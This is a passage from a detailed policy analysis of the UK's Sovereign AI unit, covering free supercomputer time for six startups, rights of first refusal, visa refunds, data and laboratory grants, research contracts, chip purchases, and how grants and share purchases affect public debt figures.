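- a material compute requirement, meaning that the project needs a lot of computing.

Applicants must also do substantial AI research and development in Britain. The eligible fields are largely the fund's priority sectors, plus "dual-use systems", which have both civilian and military uses.

The fourth criterion covers how much computing a project needs, but not whether the company or its investors could pay for it. A startup with £50 million in the bank could therefore meet all four published criteria. Another AIRR scheme, a pilot that gives companies credit to spend with commercial cloud providers, directly scores applicants on what difference the public support would make. The unit may consider this informally. At the launch, the UK Government described the allocations as going where access to large-scale computing was "the binding constraint on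 progress".

The unit also relies more on its own judgement than the open access call for researchers does. Applicants to that call review each other's proposals, and a partial lottery then helps decide among the good ones. Neither method would suit the unit well, because startups would not want rivals to read their plans, and the unit couldn't use a lottery to favour the company that matters most to the country.

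Recipients go through due diligence and must obey UK law, including copyright law. In a House of Lords debate on 1 June 2026, a peer asked whether the fund would support companies that train models abroad on copyrighted work without a licence. The minister replied that companies must comply with applicable UK law, and that those with "grant-funded compute allocations" must comply with copyright law during the funded work. She did not rule out supporting a company that trains on unlicensed work overseas in a separate project. The phrase "grant-funded" also shows that the government treats the supercomputer time as a kind of grant, so subsidy law applies to it.

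At the launch, the government promised to assess applications as they arrived and was already talking to about 30 firms. By September 2026 the round had closed, although the unit's page still opened by inviting applications. An apparently later version of Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes the "initial round" as closed and no longer gives the figure of one million hours. The word "initial" suggests that the unit plans another round, but the page gives no date. In October, the Sovereign AI home page was still advertising up to a million GPU hours.

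### The first six recipients

The six companies work in different fields. The government's launch notes and NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describe their projects.

| Company | What it is building | What it needs the time for |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente | Models of biological data, for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's | Training a model that combines five kinds of biological data |
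| Cosine | AI that writes software for defence, finance and other sensitive fields | Training a large new model |
| Cursive | AI agents that keep learning as people use them | Developing models that can take in far more information at once |
| Doubleword | Software that runs AI models more cheaply | Testing and running models at scale |
| Twig Bio | Microbes that make ingredients for industry | Training a model that designs new strains |
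| Odyssey | "World models", which learn from sights, sounds and words | Presumably training these models |

Five of the six train their own models, which explains why computing was a constraint. A company has to pay for a large training run before it knows whether the model works or has much to show customers or investors. It can't easily start small, because some abilities only become useful in larger models. The sixth, Doubleword, works on inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, and needs many chips to test whether its software works under a heavy load.

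Cosine makes the strongest claim for the free hours. Its chief executive, Alistair Pullen, told NVIDIA that "access to Isambard enables the project, full stop". He said the company already had the people and the data, but had never had this much computing power. Cosine's model, Lumen Sovereign, is for organisations that can't risk depending on a foreign supplier. Hazell reports that BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among those helping to shape it, and that delivery is planned for late 2026.

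Hazell connects the project with an event in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers after an American export order barred foreign nationals from using them. A British model would protect its users from such an order. But the chips in Isambard-AI are American, so Britain would still depend on the United States for hardware to train the next version.

Doubleword had the clearest early results. On Isambard-AI, it loaded models 70 times faster and compressed a model's working memory to a quarter of its size without losing information. According to NVIDIA, it can run models for 90–95% less than other leading providers charge. These figures come from parties with an interest in the project's success, and they don't show what Doubleword would have achieved on rented chips.

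Prima Mente's case suggests that some companies needed the public machine less than others. NVIDIA reports that the company trained models nearly three times faster on Blackwell GPUs, which are a newer generation than the chips in Isambard-AI, so Prima Mente evidently had another source of computing. The free hours may still have let it train a larger model or start sooner, but they added to what it could already get. Cosine's chief executive, by contrast, says his project would not exist without them.

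### The right of first refusal

A right of first refusal obliges a company to offer an investment to the holder before it accepts anyone else's money. At the launch, the government said the fund had agreed such rights with "a number of" the six recipients. It said the rights would create a path from early support to later funding and ensure the public "captures value" from the use of national resources.

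Suppose a startup agrees to sell £10 million of new shares to a private venture firm at £10 each. Under a typical clause of this kind, it must offer the fund the same terms before signing, and the fund has a set time, perhaps a few weeks, to accept. The contract may let the fund buy all of the shares or only an agreed part. If the fund declines, the startup can sell to the venture firm, usually on terms no better for the buyer than those the fund turned down.

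Until the fund uses its right of first refusal, it owns no part of the startup. It has no vote and receives no money if another company buys the startup. It also does not gain from a rise in the startup's value, because such a right does not normally fix a price.

Suppose a startup is worth £20 million when it gets £2 million worth of computer time. Its new model succeeds, and investors now value the company at £100 million. The fund can invest in the next round, but it pays the same new price as other investors. If it had bought £2 million of shares at the start, they would now be worth about £9 million. A warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, would also have given it much of that gain.

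The government's claim about capturing value is only partly right, because the fund benefits from growth after it invests but not from the growth that the free computing helped to produce. The launch announcement calls the rights "investment options", which could lead a reader to expect a fixed price.

The right to invest later is still useful because the fund can offer no more than £10 million and might otherwise be left out of a popular startup's next round. The fund can also see how a company uses its computer time before risking money on it. If several of the six companies are likely to fail, this may be better for the taxpayer than buying shares in all of them at once.

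The main drawback is for the startup, because a venture firm may hesitate to spend weeks checking a company and negotiating a price if the state can then take the deal. This worry is small if the right covers, say, a tenth of the next round, but serious if it covers every share in every future round. The announcement left out how much the rights cover, how long they last and which companies granted them. It also left out whether the other companies refused or the fund never asked them. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the fund got enough in return for the free supercomputer hours.

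### The June 2026 doubling and the planned cloud credits

Demand was much higher than the network could meet. In June, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours. 5,500 GPUs running continuously for these applicants alone would need almost 17 months to supply that.

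People request more of something when it is free, so these requests don't measure how much computing British startups would buy. But the average request was for about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum, so most applicants asked for less than they could have.

The unit responded by doubling the computing available to the startups it supports, but did not give either the old or the new amount in hours. If the old amount was the £20 million a year reported in March, the new one is £40 million, or about 19 million GPU hours at October's rental price. That would be around 40% of what 5,500 GPUs can supply in a year, and less than a third of what startups had requested. The actual number of hours could be much lower if officials valued each hour above the market rate.

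Isambard-AI had not grown, so the extra hours had to come from a larger share of the machine or from capacity elsewhere. The University of Cambridge added some capacity that month when it launched Zenith, an upgrade to Dawn with about six times its performance. The UK government had promised in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* that the £36 million project would give researchers and startups free access to more chips. Zenith could free up time on Isambard-AI by taking over some of its scientific work.

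The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, partly through a new £750 million supercomputer. DSIT expected the supercomputer's first phase to start operating in early 2028 and the full service to follow in 2029–30, which is too late for a startup that needs to train its model now.

Cloud credits, which are vouchers for time on commercial providers' machines, could help sooner. In May the unit said that £250 million of them would become available later in 2026. At October's rental price they would pay for about 120 million H100 hours, nearly twice what startups had requested by June. But the government pays a commercial price for every hour and owns no machine at the end. The unit did not say how much of the £250 million would go to its own startups and how much to other AIRR users.

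The government tested the idea on a small scale in July. Its *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of credits each, or £8 million in total at most. At October's price, £400,000 would rent just under 200,000 H100 hours. Applications were open for only a week, and the rules provided for a ballot if too many companies applied.

### What researchers may lose

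When a machine is full, giving time to startups leaves less for researchers. None of the announcements includes a figure for this loss, but the size of researchers' allocations gives some idea of it. The open access call had about 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for all its successful projects, the same amount that eight startups with full allocations would use. *London Tech Week 2026* (tenpolicyupdates, 2026) reports that the government set aside 160,000 hours for open-source developers in June. That is less than a sixth of one startup's maximum.

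The startups' hours on Isambard-AI probably displace some research, at least until the network grows, because the machine seems unlikely to have idle chips often. Government guidance describes an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI research, and the open access call included a partial lottery because its organisers expected more good proposals than they could support.

Under the terms of the open access call, the business department and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, may pause a project's supercomputer access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The terms do not define a high-priority project, so it is unclear whether a startup backed by the unit would count as one.

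## Visas, grants for shared data and government contracts

The unit offers three other kinds of help: quick visas for foreign staff, grants for datasets and laboratories that many companies can use, and contracts to develop technology for government departments. A company doesn't have to sell shares to the fund to get any of them, although the best visa terms go to companies the fund has invested in. The unit may end up spending more on grants and contracts than on shares.

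### The visa offer

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), the government promised to pay for up to ten visas for each company the fund invests in, and to decide on each visa within one working day. The companies would also get a Home Office contact for sorting out delays and an introduction to the Global Talent Taskforce, a government team that recruits leading researchers and entrepreneurs from abroad.

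The fast track speeds up visa decisions but doesn't change who may enter Britain. Lewis Silkin points out that the government created no special AI visa, so each recruit must qualify under an existing route. Employers most often use the Skilled Worker visa, which requires the company to have a sponsor licence (the Home Office's permission to sponsor foreign workers) and to offer a graduate-level job. The salary must be at least £41,700 for most first-time applicants, or the going rate for the occupation if that is higher. The Global Talent visa has no minimum salary and needs no sponsor, but an approved body normally has to endorse the applicant as a leader or potential leader in the field.

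The one-day decision is effectively the Home Office's super-priority service, which most applicants can already buy. It covers only the last step, after the company has its licence and the applicant has submitted documents and fingerprints, so a new engineer might start within weeks but not within days. The part of the offer that a startup can't buy is the Home Office contact, which is useful mainly when an application gets stuck.

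### What the visa scheme pays back

The unit later turned the promise of free visas into a refund, called the Visa Reimbursement Scheme. A company pays the visa fees, then claims them back once the Home Office has granted the visa and the recruit has started work. A company in which the unit has bought shares can claim for up to ten hires until March 2030. Some companies that have received only supercomputer time, a grant or a research contract can claim for five. The jobs must be research and development roles based in Britain.

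Companies in the second group have to apply, and one criterion is a strong British base. Officials consider where the company is registered and run, where its technical staff work, how much tax it is likely to pay in Britain and what it says about its future there. This test is stricter than the unit's general description of the startups it supports, which a company could meet through its founders alone.

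The refund covers six visa routes, and Sovereign AI lists the eligible costs. A small startup that hires an engineer from abroad on a three-year Skilled Worker visa would get back about £6,800 at the Home Office's rates from the start of 2026.

| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Visa application | £769 |
| Certificate of sponsorship, the employer's record of the job offer | £525 |
| Immigration Health Surcharge, for use of the NHS (three years at £1,035) | £3,105 |
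| Immigration Skills Charge, a levy on the employer (three years at £480) | £1,440 |
| Super-priority decision | £1,000 |
| Total | £6,839 |

The Home Office raises its fees most years, so the same hire probably costs a little more now. Lewis Silkin puts the cost at £3,000 to £14,000 per person. Longer visas cost more, mainly because the surcharge and the levy rise with each year of the visa.

Ten hires like this one would save the company about £68,000, which is less than 7% of the fund's smallest investment. Some of that money is also available from the UK government's *Visa Fees Reimbursement Scheme for Scale-Ups*, which is open to growing companies in clean energy, life sciences and digital technology, whether or not the unit supports them. The immigration law firm Fragomen gives its limits as £5,000 per hire and £25,000 per business per year. A company can't claim from both schemes,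 so a startup that makes all ten hires in one year is at least £43,000 better off with the unit's scheme. One that hires slowly might do as well with the general scheme, which also covers application fees for family members.

The state gets no shares or repayment for any of this, but it gains the recruit's work and taxes for as long as the recruit stays in Britain. It is unclear how many companies have used the scheme.

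### Grants for datasets and automated laboratories

The Strategic Assets Programme pays for things that many AI companies need but no single company has much reason to build. A drug discovery startup could spend millions measuring how molecules behave. Its rivals would benefit without paying if it published the results, and would each have to repeat the work if it kept them secret.

The programme currently covers datasets and automated laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human help. The unit's *Sovereign AI open call autonomous labs preliminary market engagement*, published in November 2025, had already invited proposals for such laboratories and suggested that support might combine funding, supercomputer time and technical help.

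The first round of grants opened on the day of the unit's launch, with deadlines on 7 May and 5 June 2026. It offered £9 million in total, in grants of £1 million to £9 million, so it could fund between one and nine bids. Any organisation registered in Britain could lead a bid, including universities and charities, and foreign partners could join. Assessors scored each bid on feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, and a bid needed at least four out of five on each. The Investment Committee then judged its strategic fit and made the final decision, so the same people apparently choose both the fund's share purchases and the grants.

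How much the grant covers depends on who will profit from the asset. Sovereign AI runs two tracks:

- On the non-commercial track, the creator gives up any commercial use of the results and opens them to everyone on equal terms. The grant can then cover all eligible costs.
- On the commercial track, the creator may profit. The grant normally covers up to half the cost, and private money must cover the rest.

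A dataset that costs £4 million to build could therefore get £4 million on the first track and £2 million on the second. The second figure could rise to £2.8 million, or 70% of the cost, but only if the project would not go ahead with less funding, the applicant asks for the minimum necessary, and other organisations get broad access that the government can enforce. The published criteria for free supercomputer time include no condition like the first.

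The grants pay for building an asset and preparing it for first use, but not for running it afterwards. This is a bigger problem on the non-commercial track, because the creator can't sell access to cover running costs. An automated laboratory needs technicians, chemicals and repairs every year, so an open one would need another funder soon after it was finished.

The law firm CMS called the first version of the programme modest. The unit told applicants to expect a decision about a month after each deadline, but it does not seem to have announced any winners. The larger £160 million programme was due later in 2026 but had apparently not opened by early December.

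### OpenBind, the early example

OpenBind, the drug discovery consortium the unit backed before this programme existed, is the best guide to what a shared asset might look like. The UK government announced the consortium in June 2025 in *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*.

Most medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. AI can now predict the shapes of proteins well, but it is much worse at predicting which molecules will attach to them and how strongly. The University of Oxford, whose scientists help lead the consortium, blames this largely on a shortage of experimental data.

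OpenBind produces the missing data at Diamond Light Source, the national facility in Oxfordshire that makes extremely bright X-rays. Automated equipment makes candidate molecules and combines them with a protein, and the X-rays show where each molecule sits. Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* gives a target of more than 500,000 structures of proteins with molecules attached in five years, twenty times as many as scientists had collected in the previous fifty years.

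The first results came out eleven months after the announcement. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) calls them a milestone. They cover 699 compounds attached to a protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. That is about 0.14% of the target. The consortium may have collected more than it has released, and setting up an automated process usually takes much of the first year. But to reach the target on time, the consortium would have to produce roughly 120,000 structures a year from then on.

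Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* describes the data as open, so a company in Boston can use it as freely as one in Oxford. This openness is the main difference between funding the dataset and buying shares. An open dataset can help hundreds of companies at once, including ones that don't exist yet, but the state has no claim on their profits and can't reserve the benefit for Britain.

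### Research contracts with government departments

Under the R&D Procurement Scheme, a department describes a problem, and startups and other small companies compete for contracts to develop and test a solution. The UK Government launched it on 31 August 2026 with four challenges, each with a partner:

- **Health:** AI that automates routine work, coordinates care or supports decisions in the NHS, with the Department of Health and Social Care.
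- **Defence:** AI that connects data and models across military systems, with the Ministry of Defence. It has to work for troops in the field who may have no connection to a network.
- **Computing:** hardware or software that gets more work out of public supercomputers, with DBIST and a laboratory at ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.
- **AI agents:** ways for organisations to assess and reduce the risks of AI that carries out tasks by itself, with the National Cyber Security Centre.

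Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) puts the contracts at £250,000 to £10 million each, with most around £1–3 million. Startups often can't bid for public contracts because the buyer requires a minimum turnover or cash reserve. This scheme has no such requirements, and it can pay companies in advance if they would otherwise run short of cash.

A research contract pays a company to work on a problem the government has chosen, while a grant supports a project the applicant proposes. The two can look much alike to the company, since both bring in money without requiring it to sell shares.

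| Type of support | Who chooses the project | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | The company | Shares, which it may later sell |
| Strategic Assets grant | The applicant, within the unit's priority fields | A dataset or laboratory that others can use |
| Research contract | The government sets the problem, and companies propose solutions | A tested prototype and, probably, the right to use it |

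In the April 2026 *Request for Information* that first proposed the scheme, copied on the tender site Stotles, the company owns the intellectual property it brings to the project and any it creates there, meaning the code, designs and patents. The government keeps a right to use the new work, partly to comply with procurement law. The government does not try to make money from that work, so the Treasury would get no royalties if a startup built a scheduling system for the NHS and then sold it to hospitals in twenty countries.

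These terms are generous, but they make sense if the aim is to help the company grow. A startup that gave up its code would have little to sell to anyone else, and private investors would be less interested in it. The state can still profit if the fund has bought shares in the company.

The scheme pays only for what officials call a demonstrator, a working version that users test in real conditions. A department that wanted to use the product more widely would have to pay for it from its own budget and, in most cases, agree a new contract. A startup could therefore finish a successful project and still have no customer.

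### The first two contracts

The unit awarded its first contracts on 2 December 2026, three months after the launch. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) names the winners as the defence company Arondite and Doubleword, one of the first six startups to get free supercomputer time.

Arondite's contract is worth £3.1 million. The company's software, Cobalt, helps military units plan and run missions. The new work will let them switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, which should make the armed forces less dependent on any one supplier. The contract is a weaker example of the scheme opening government to newcomers, because the Royal Navy and an army brigade already use Cobalt, and Arondite had recently won a separate Navy contract worth millions.

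Doubleword will get £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) hosted on computers in Britain. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reports that the company calls the project His Majesty's Token Service (models read and write text in small pieces called tokens) and will test it first on the public supercomputers. It will also help officials compare these models with closed ones hosted overseas on quality, cost, speed and energy use in real government tasks.

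The comparison may be the most useful part, since it would give departments their own evidence on whether they need to pay for foreign models. The aim of halving the cost of each unit of AI output is harder to assess. Doubleword has already tripled the efficiency of such work on Isambard-AI, which should cut the cost by two-thirds if other expenses stay the same. The new target must therefore use a different baseline, which the announcement doesn't give.

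Neither contract belongs to the health or AI agent challenge, and a second round was due to open on 7 December.

### How the contract budget grew

Officials valued the scheme at £80 million in the April notice and at up to £100 million when it opened. Sovereign AI still advertised £100 million in September, but the figure was £180 million by the time of the first awards. The government nearly doubled the budget before any contract had produced a result, although it had described the first four competitions as a test of how the scheme would work.

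The £80 million increase exactly matches the gap between the Treasury's and the Cabinet Office's figures for the October Budget, so this part of the new money probably went to research contracts. If so, the fund could spend at most £278 million or £560 million on shares, depending on whether the original R&D offer comes out of the unit's £500 million.

The contracts and the planned grants now add up to as much as £340 million. If the lower estimate for shares is right, the unit will spend more on grants and contracts than on shares.

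### The promise to buy British AI chips

The government has also promised to buy AI chips from British companies. The money comes from the budget for a new public supercomputer, not from the unit, but the purchases affect some of the same startups.

The original £100 million promise, in Narayan's letter of November 2025, applied only once the chips reached a performance benchmark. This is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it turns out good enough. The company still has to raise the money to develop the product, but it can show investors the buyer's promise. In the purest form of the deal, the buyer pays nothing if the product fails, whereas a grant funder has usually spent the money by then.

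The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June and specified chips for inference. It announced a further £250 million for other specialised hardware. Officials planned to award the first contracts that summer but did not do so until 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) lists contracts worth £146.8 million in total with three suppliers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

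EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the supercomputer containing the new chips should start running in early 2028, and that the government did not say how much each company would get. It is unclear whether any of the companies had chips that met the benchmark when they won the contracts, or how much of the money depends on meeting it later. If the payments don't depend on it, the taxpayer carries more of the risk than the original promise implied.

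The fund owns shares in two of the three companies, Fractile and OLIX. This makes the state a part-owner and a customer of each, and a large order probably makes its shares more valuable. An equal split of the order would give each company about £49 million, nearly five times the most the fund will invest in a company at one time.

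## The government's case against relying on grants or private investors alone

The speeches, answers to Parliament and strategy papers of ministers and the unit's leaders add up to an argument in five steps:

1. Britain is good at starting AI companies.
2. As these companies grow, they can't get enough money or computing power at home.
3. They then raise money abroad, sell to foreign buyers or move, and other countries gain much of the benefit.
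4. The state can invest early, show other investors that it believes in a company, and offer help that no private firm can.
5. If the state owns shares, the public gains when the company succeeds.

### Companies that start well and leave

There is good evidence that Britain starts AI companies well. In its May 2026 strategy, Sovereign AI put venture investment in British AI at $7.9 billion in the previous year, double the earlier figure. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* gives the sum as £6 billion and reports the government's complaint that too many firms still fail to turn research into large businesses.

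The government's favourite example of success is Wayve, which hosted the launch. IFA Magazine's *Securing the UK's future in the modern age*, which reprints the launch statement, describes Wayve's growth from two engineers with a smartphone on the roof of a small Renault to a company worth £6.6 billion. But Wayve grew this large before the fund existed, and with foreign help. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, named Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among its supporters.

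James Wise, the unit's chair, thinks the main problem is a shortage of large sums for companies that are already growing. In the Anglofuturism podcast episode *James Wise*, he gives the example of Anthropic raising $65 billion in a single round, which he says no British institution could have provided. That is about £49 billion, or more than 75 times the unit's budget. Wise also blames a weak London stock market, which leads companies to list abroad, and pension funds that no longer buy many shares.

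He blames the pension funds' withdrawal on a cap on fees, which treated a venture manager who spends ten years helping to build a company like a hedge fund that buys a share at the press of a button. Before they withdrew, pension funds for coal miners and supermarket workers had put 1–2% of their money into one of his early funds. His fund invested in companies including the finance company Revolut, and he says it left the pension funds' members thousands of pounds better off. Since then, he says, Canadians, Danes and Americans have shared in Britain's successes, but few British people have.

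Ministers say Britain loses the rewards of its own inventions in this way. Announcing the investment in the chip designer Fractile in November 2026, Narayan complained that others had built too much of the resulting technology, industry and wealth elsewhere, according to the Cabinet Office. Kendall promised founders they would never have to choose between "your ambition and your home".

Wise is less gloomy about foreign ownership. He doesn't see Google's purchase of the London AI company DeepMind as a simple loss, because the team stayed, its staff pay British income tax, and Google's parent company has spent billions on its work. If he is right, a sale abroad can be a good result for Britain, and the government's argument applies mainly to companies whose staff and research would leave too.

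### What the state is supposed to add

The first argument against relying on private investors is that a private fund earns nothing extra if its chip company also makes Britain less dependent on a foreign supplier. The fund will therefore tend to invest less in such companies than would be best for the country.

Wise divides sovereignty into three levels. The lowest is resilience, which means that nobody can switch off Britain's chips overnight. This may need only three or four suppliers rather than a British one. Above that is economic sovereignty, where people in Britain share in the profits. The highest is a company under British law and regulation. He dismisses complete self-sufficiency because producing a single word fragment with a GPT model depends on about 35 countries. Ministers have taken the same line. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in a Lords debate recorded by Parallel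 Parliament (2026), said the fund was meant to reduce strategic dependence and give Britain a stake in AI, and was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers".

The unit's leaders also say that founders need more than money, and that only the state can provide supercomputer time, quick visas and government contracts together. Some founders agree, including Cosine's chief executive, who credits free time on Isambard-AI with making his company's main project possible. Sovereign AI expects this support to signal to private investors that the government believes in a startup and its field, and that public-sector customers are waiting.

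Ministers criticise traditional public support mainly for being slow and scattered. Kendall complained that decisions pass between too many departments and are made by people who may not have the right experience. She contrasted this with an independent committee working at the speed of venture capital. In its launch statement, the government promised to move from "fragmented support" to long-term backing for companies in strategic fields.

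They also want the public to gain from the risks it takes. The podcast's hosts describe the fund's rule as "taxpayer takes the loss, taxpayer keeps the upside". Travers Smith connects this idea with the economist Mariana Mazzucato's book *The Entrepreneurial State*. In her model, public money supports young companies through the "Valley of Death", the period when they have spent their early funding but have few sales. The state keeps its shares when private investors arrive, and a few large successes cover the losses from the failures. With grants alone, the state would have no shares in the successful companies to offset those losses.

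Narayan (2026) went further in a written answer in March, saying that a stake in AI would protect people "from future economic shocks". He may have meant that if AI puts people out of work, the public should at least own some of the companies that profit. The fund is much too small to provide that protection. If it put £640 million into shares and their value rose fivefold, they would be worth £3.2 billion, or about £46 for each person in Britain. His argument better supports having strong AI companies in Britain, which would bring jobs and taxes as well as profits on shares.

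### How the unit differs from a grant and a private fund

The table compares the unit's share purchases with typical grants and private venture funds. "Not published" means the information does not appear in the unit's strategy, on its home page or in its advertisement for a managing partner.

| | Grant | Private venture fund | The unit's share purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder gets back | No money, though sometimes open research or data | Proceeds from selling shares | Proceeds from selling shares, and any wider benefit to Britain |
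| Who chooses | Officials or outside assessors | The fund's partners | A committee led by a civil servant |
| Main test | Does the project meet the published criteria? | Could the company become enormous? | Could it become enormous, and does it matter to Britain? |
| Speed | Usually months | Usually weeks | Apparently weeks |
| Conditions | Spend the money on the agreed project | Normal investor rights | Normal investor rights, with no duty to stay in Britain |
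| Tolerance of failure | Varies, but the money is gone either way | High, if a few companies do very well | High in principle, but the accepted level of loss is not published |
| Time horizon | The length of the project | About ten years | Not published |
| Staff pay | Salary | Salary and a share of profits | Pay and any profit share not published |
| Follow-on money | Usually a new application | Often held back for the best companies | Possible, but any reserve is not published |
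| Exit | None | Sale before the fund closes | Policy not published |

On the first five rows, the unit is close to a private fund, except that it also tests for strategic value. It is harder to judge on the last five, which matter more as the companies get older.

Pay could make a large difference to which companies the fund chooses. Private managers receive carried interest, which *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026) describes as a share of a fund's profits that grows as the profits do. In the earlier example of a £100 million fund, the managers' share was about £26 million, and they would have received none of it without the best company. An official on a fixed salary gains nothing from such a success but may have to explain a public failure to MPs. It is therefore safer for the official to choose a respectable company that will probably survive, which is the wrong kind for a venture fund.

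A fixed salary also has the advantage that an official has no personal reason to prefer a foreign buyer who offers slightly more for a company, as a manager with a profit share would. Sovereign AI's advertisement for a managing partner asked for someone with a record in deeptech investment who was motivated "by public service". It may be able to attract good investors on those terms for a few years, but it will be competing with firms that could pay them far more.

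The state can also wait longer for returns than a private fund, because it has no outside investors expecting their money back after ten years. In practice, politics may make it less patient. The department that launched the fund lasted only three months after the launch, and the budget appears to cover four years, while successful startups often need longer than that before a sale.

Private funds are often as secretive as the unit about how much they put into each company, but they do tell their own investors the amounts.

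### How public accounts treat grants and shares

A grant and a share purchase of the same size can affect the government's debt figures differently, because the state receives an asset in exchange for its cash only when it buys shares. That asset may later rise or fall in value. The Treasury calls loans and share purchases "financial transactions".

The difference matters because of the government's fiscal rules, which limit its borrowing. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) sets two main ones:

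- By 2029–30, revenue must at least cover day-to-day spending.
- By the same year, debt must be falling as a share of the economy.

For its debt rule, the government now uses public sector net financial liabilities, which is everything the public sector owes minus the financial assets it owns, including shares in private companies. The older measure, public sector net debt, subtracts only assets that the government can quickly turn into cash, which excludes shares in a startup.

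Suppose the government borrows £10 million and either gives it to a startup as a grant or buys shares with it. The table shows how much each choice has raised (+) or lowered (−) debt at each point, leaving out interest and any extra tax the company pays.

| What happens | Grant, either measure (£ million) | Shares, current measure (£ million) | Shares, older measure (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
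| The government pays out £10 million | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| The company fails | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Or the company does well and the shares triple in value | +10 | −20 | +10 |
| The government then sells the shares for £30 million | +10 | −20 | −20 |

Under the current measure, buying shares does not raise the debt figure on the day of purchase. If the company fails, the shares become worthless and the figure rises by the same £10 million that a grant would have added, only later. If the company does well, the figure improves before the government sells any shares. HM Treasury's *Financial Transaction Checklist March 2025* (2025) requires departments to work out the effect on both measures, and it counts changes in the value of shares only in the current one. Those values are uncertain for a startup, because nobody trades its shares daily and the best guide may be the price in its last funding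 round.

The rule on day-to-day spending makes less difference to the choice between grants and shares, because share purchases count as capital spending and grants for research or equipment usually do too. But the interest on money borrowed for either is day-to-day spending, and the government has to pay it every year until the shares bring in cash.

The change of measure in autumn 2024 made share purchases more attractive to ministers. Under the old measure, ministers sometimes had to cut other spending to pay for financial transactions, according to *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Without that deterrent, departments may make more low-quality investments. The Treasury expects financial transactions to rise from 1.6% of departments' capital budgets in 2025–26 to 5.8% in 2029–30.

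The accounting treatment probably isn't the main reason the government chose shares for the unit, because the sums are too small. In the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury expected to meet the debt rule with £24 billion to spare in 2029–30. If the unit gave away £640 million in grants in that one year, it would use less than 3% of that margin. The accounting may still have helped the unit's supporters inside government, since they could ask for money that would not immediately raise the debt figure.

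The Treasury has tried to stop departments from treating shares as if they cost nothing. HM Treasury's *Financial Transaction Control Framework* (2025) keeps money for financial transactions in a separate part of a department's budget, and the department can't move it to grants without permission. Officials must therefore know how much of the unit's money is for shares, although the announcements don't make this clear. The Treasury also wants large or complex investments to go through institutions it has approved for the purpose. It had approved five by March 2026. BTI does not appear to be one of them, so the fund presumably needed special agreement.

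Departments must also explain why private investors have not provided the money, compare buying shares with giving grants or using other tools, and plan how they will sell the shares. They may instead plan to keep the shares permanently if they can justify it, which might suit a company that matters to national security.

The most demanding requirement is on returns. The Treasury accepts that some investments will fail, so it judges the whole portfolio. The portfolio should earn more than the government pays to borrow, or the department must state from the start that it expects a loss and account for the cost. If the government borrows at 5% a year, a £10 million investment held for eight years must bring in £14.8 million for the taxpayer to break even.

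The unit has not published a target for returns. A low target would let it give more weight to national benefit, while a high one would push it towards companies that private investors already want. The Treasury recommends a ceiling on returns for its approved institutions as well as a minimum, partly so that they do not displace private money. But the National Audit Office found that it was still unclear how public investors should trade off returns against policy aims, which the unit needs to decide because it has both.

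### Which parts of the case need shares

Someone could accept almost everything the government says about British AI companies and still oppose the state buying shares in them. The Australian Department of Finance tells officials to consider loans, contracts and similar options before equity, because equity usually ties up public money for longer and takes more work to manage.

The government can address startups' shortage of computing power by providing it, their difficulty hiring foreign engineers by speeding up visas and paying for them, and their difficulty winning government customers by changing how departments buy. None of this requires buying shares. At its launch, the unit gave six companies computing time without taking a stake in them. Its rules also let startups that haven't sold it shares compete for research contracts, and let some of them claim visa refunds, though for fewer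 hires than the companies it invests in. Private investors can't match this support, so the best argument that the unit is original doesn't depend on its fund.

Fixing the shortage of growth capital requires investment, but in much larger amounts than the fund provides. Travers Smith mentions the European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, which has €5 billion and will make investments of €100 million or more. Investments of that size, and changes to the rules on pension funds, are closer to what Wise's diagnosis requires. The government could reasonably reply that an early investment helps a company grow enough to attract large sums, and that the British Business Bank can join later, but the fund's shares would then be only a small part of the solution.

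The government doesn't need to buy shares to send a signal to private investors, either. The unit's own evidence is its report that £100 million of grants under the Investor Partnerships programme of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, led to more than £1.25 billion of later private investment. The grants may not have caused that investment, but the figures support grants at least as much as shares.

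The unit's historical examples are mixed too. It cites the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American vaccine company Moderna as companies that early government support helped to build. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital, but the United States backed Moderna with research money and large vaccine orders and took no shares.

A share purchase may still be a more convincing signal than a grant, because officials have paid a market price and can lose money if they are wrong. It also gives the company more freedom. A startup that finds its first product won't sell can spend an investor's money on a different one, while a grant normally ties it to the project in its application. This helps young AI companies, whose plans may be out of date within months.

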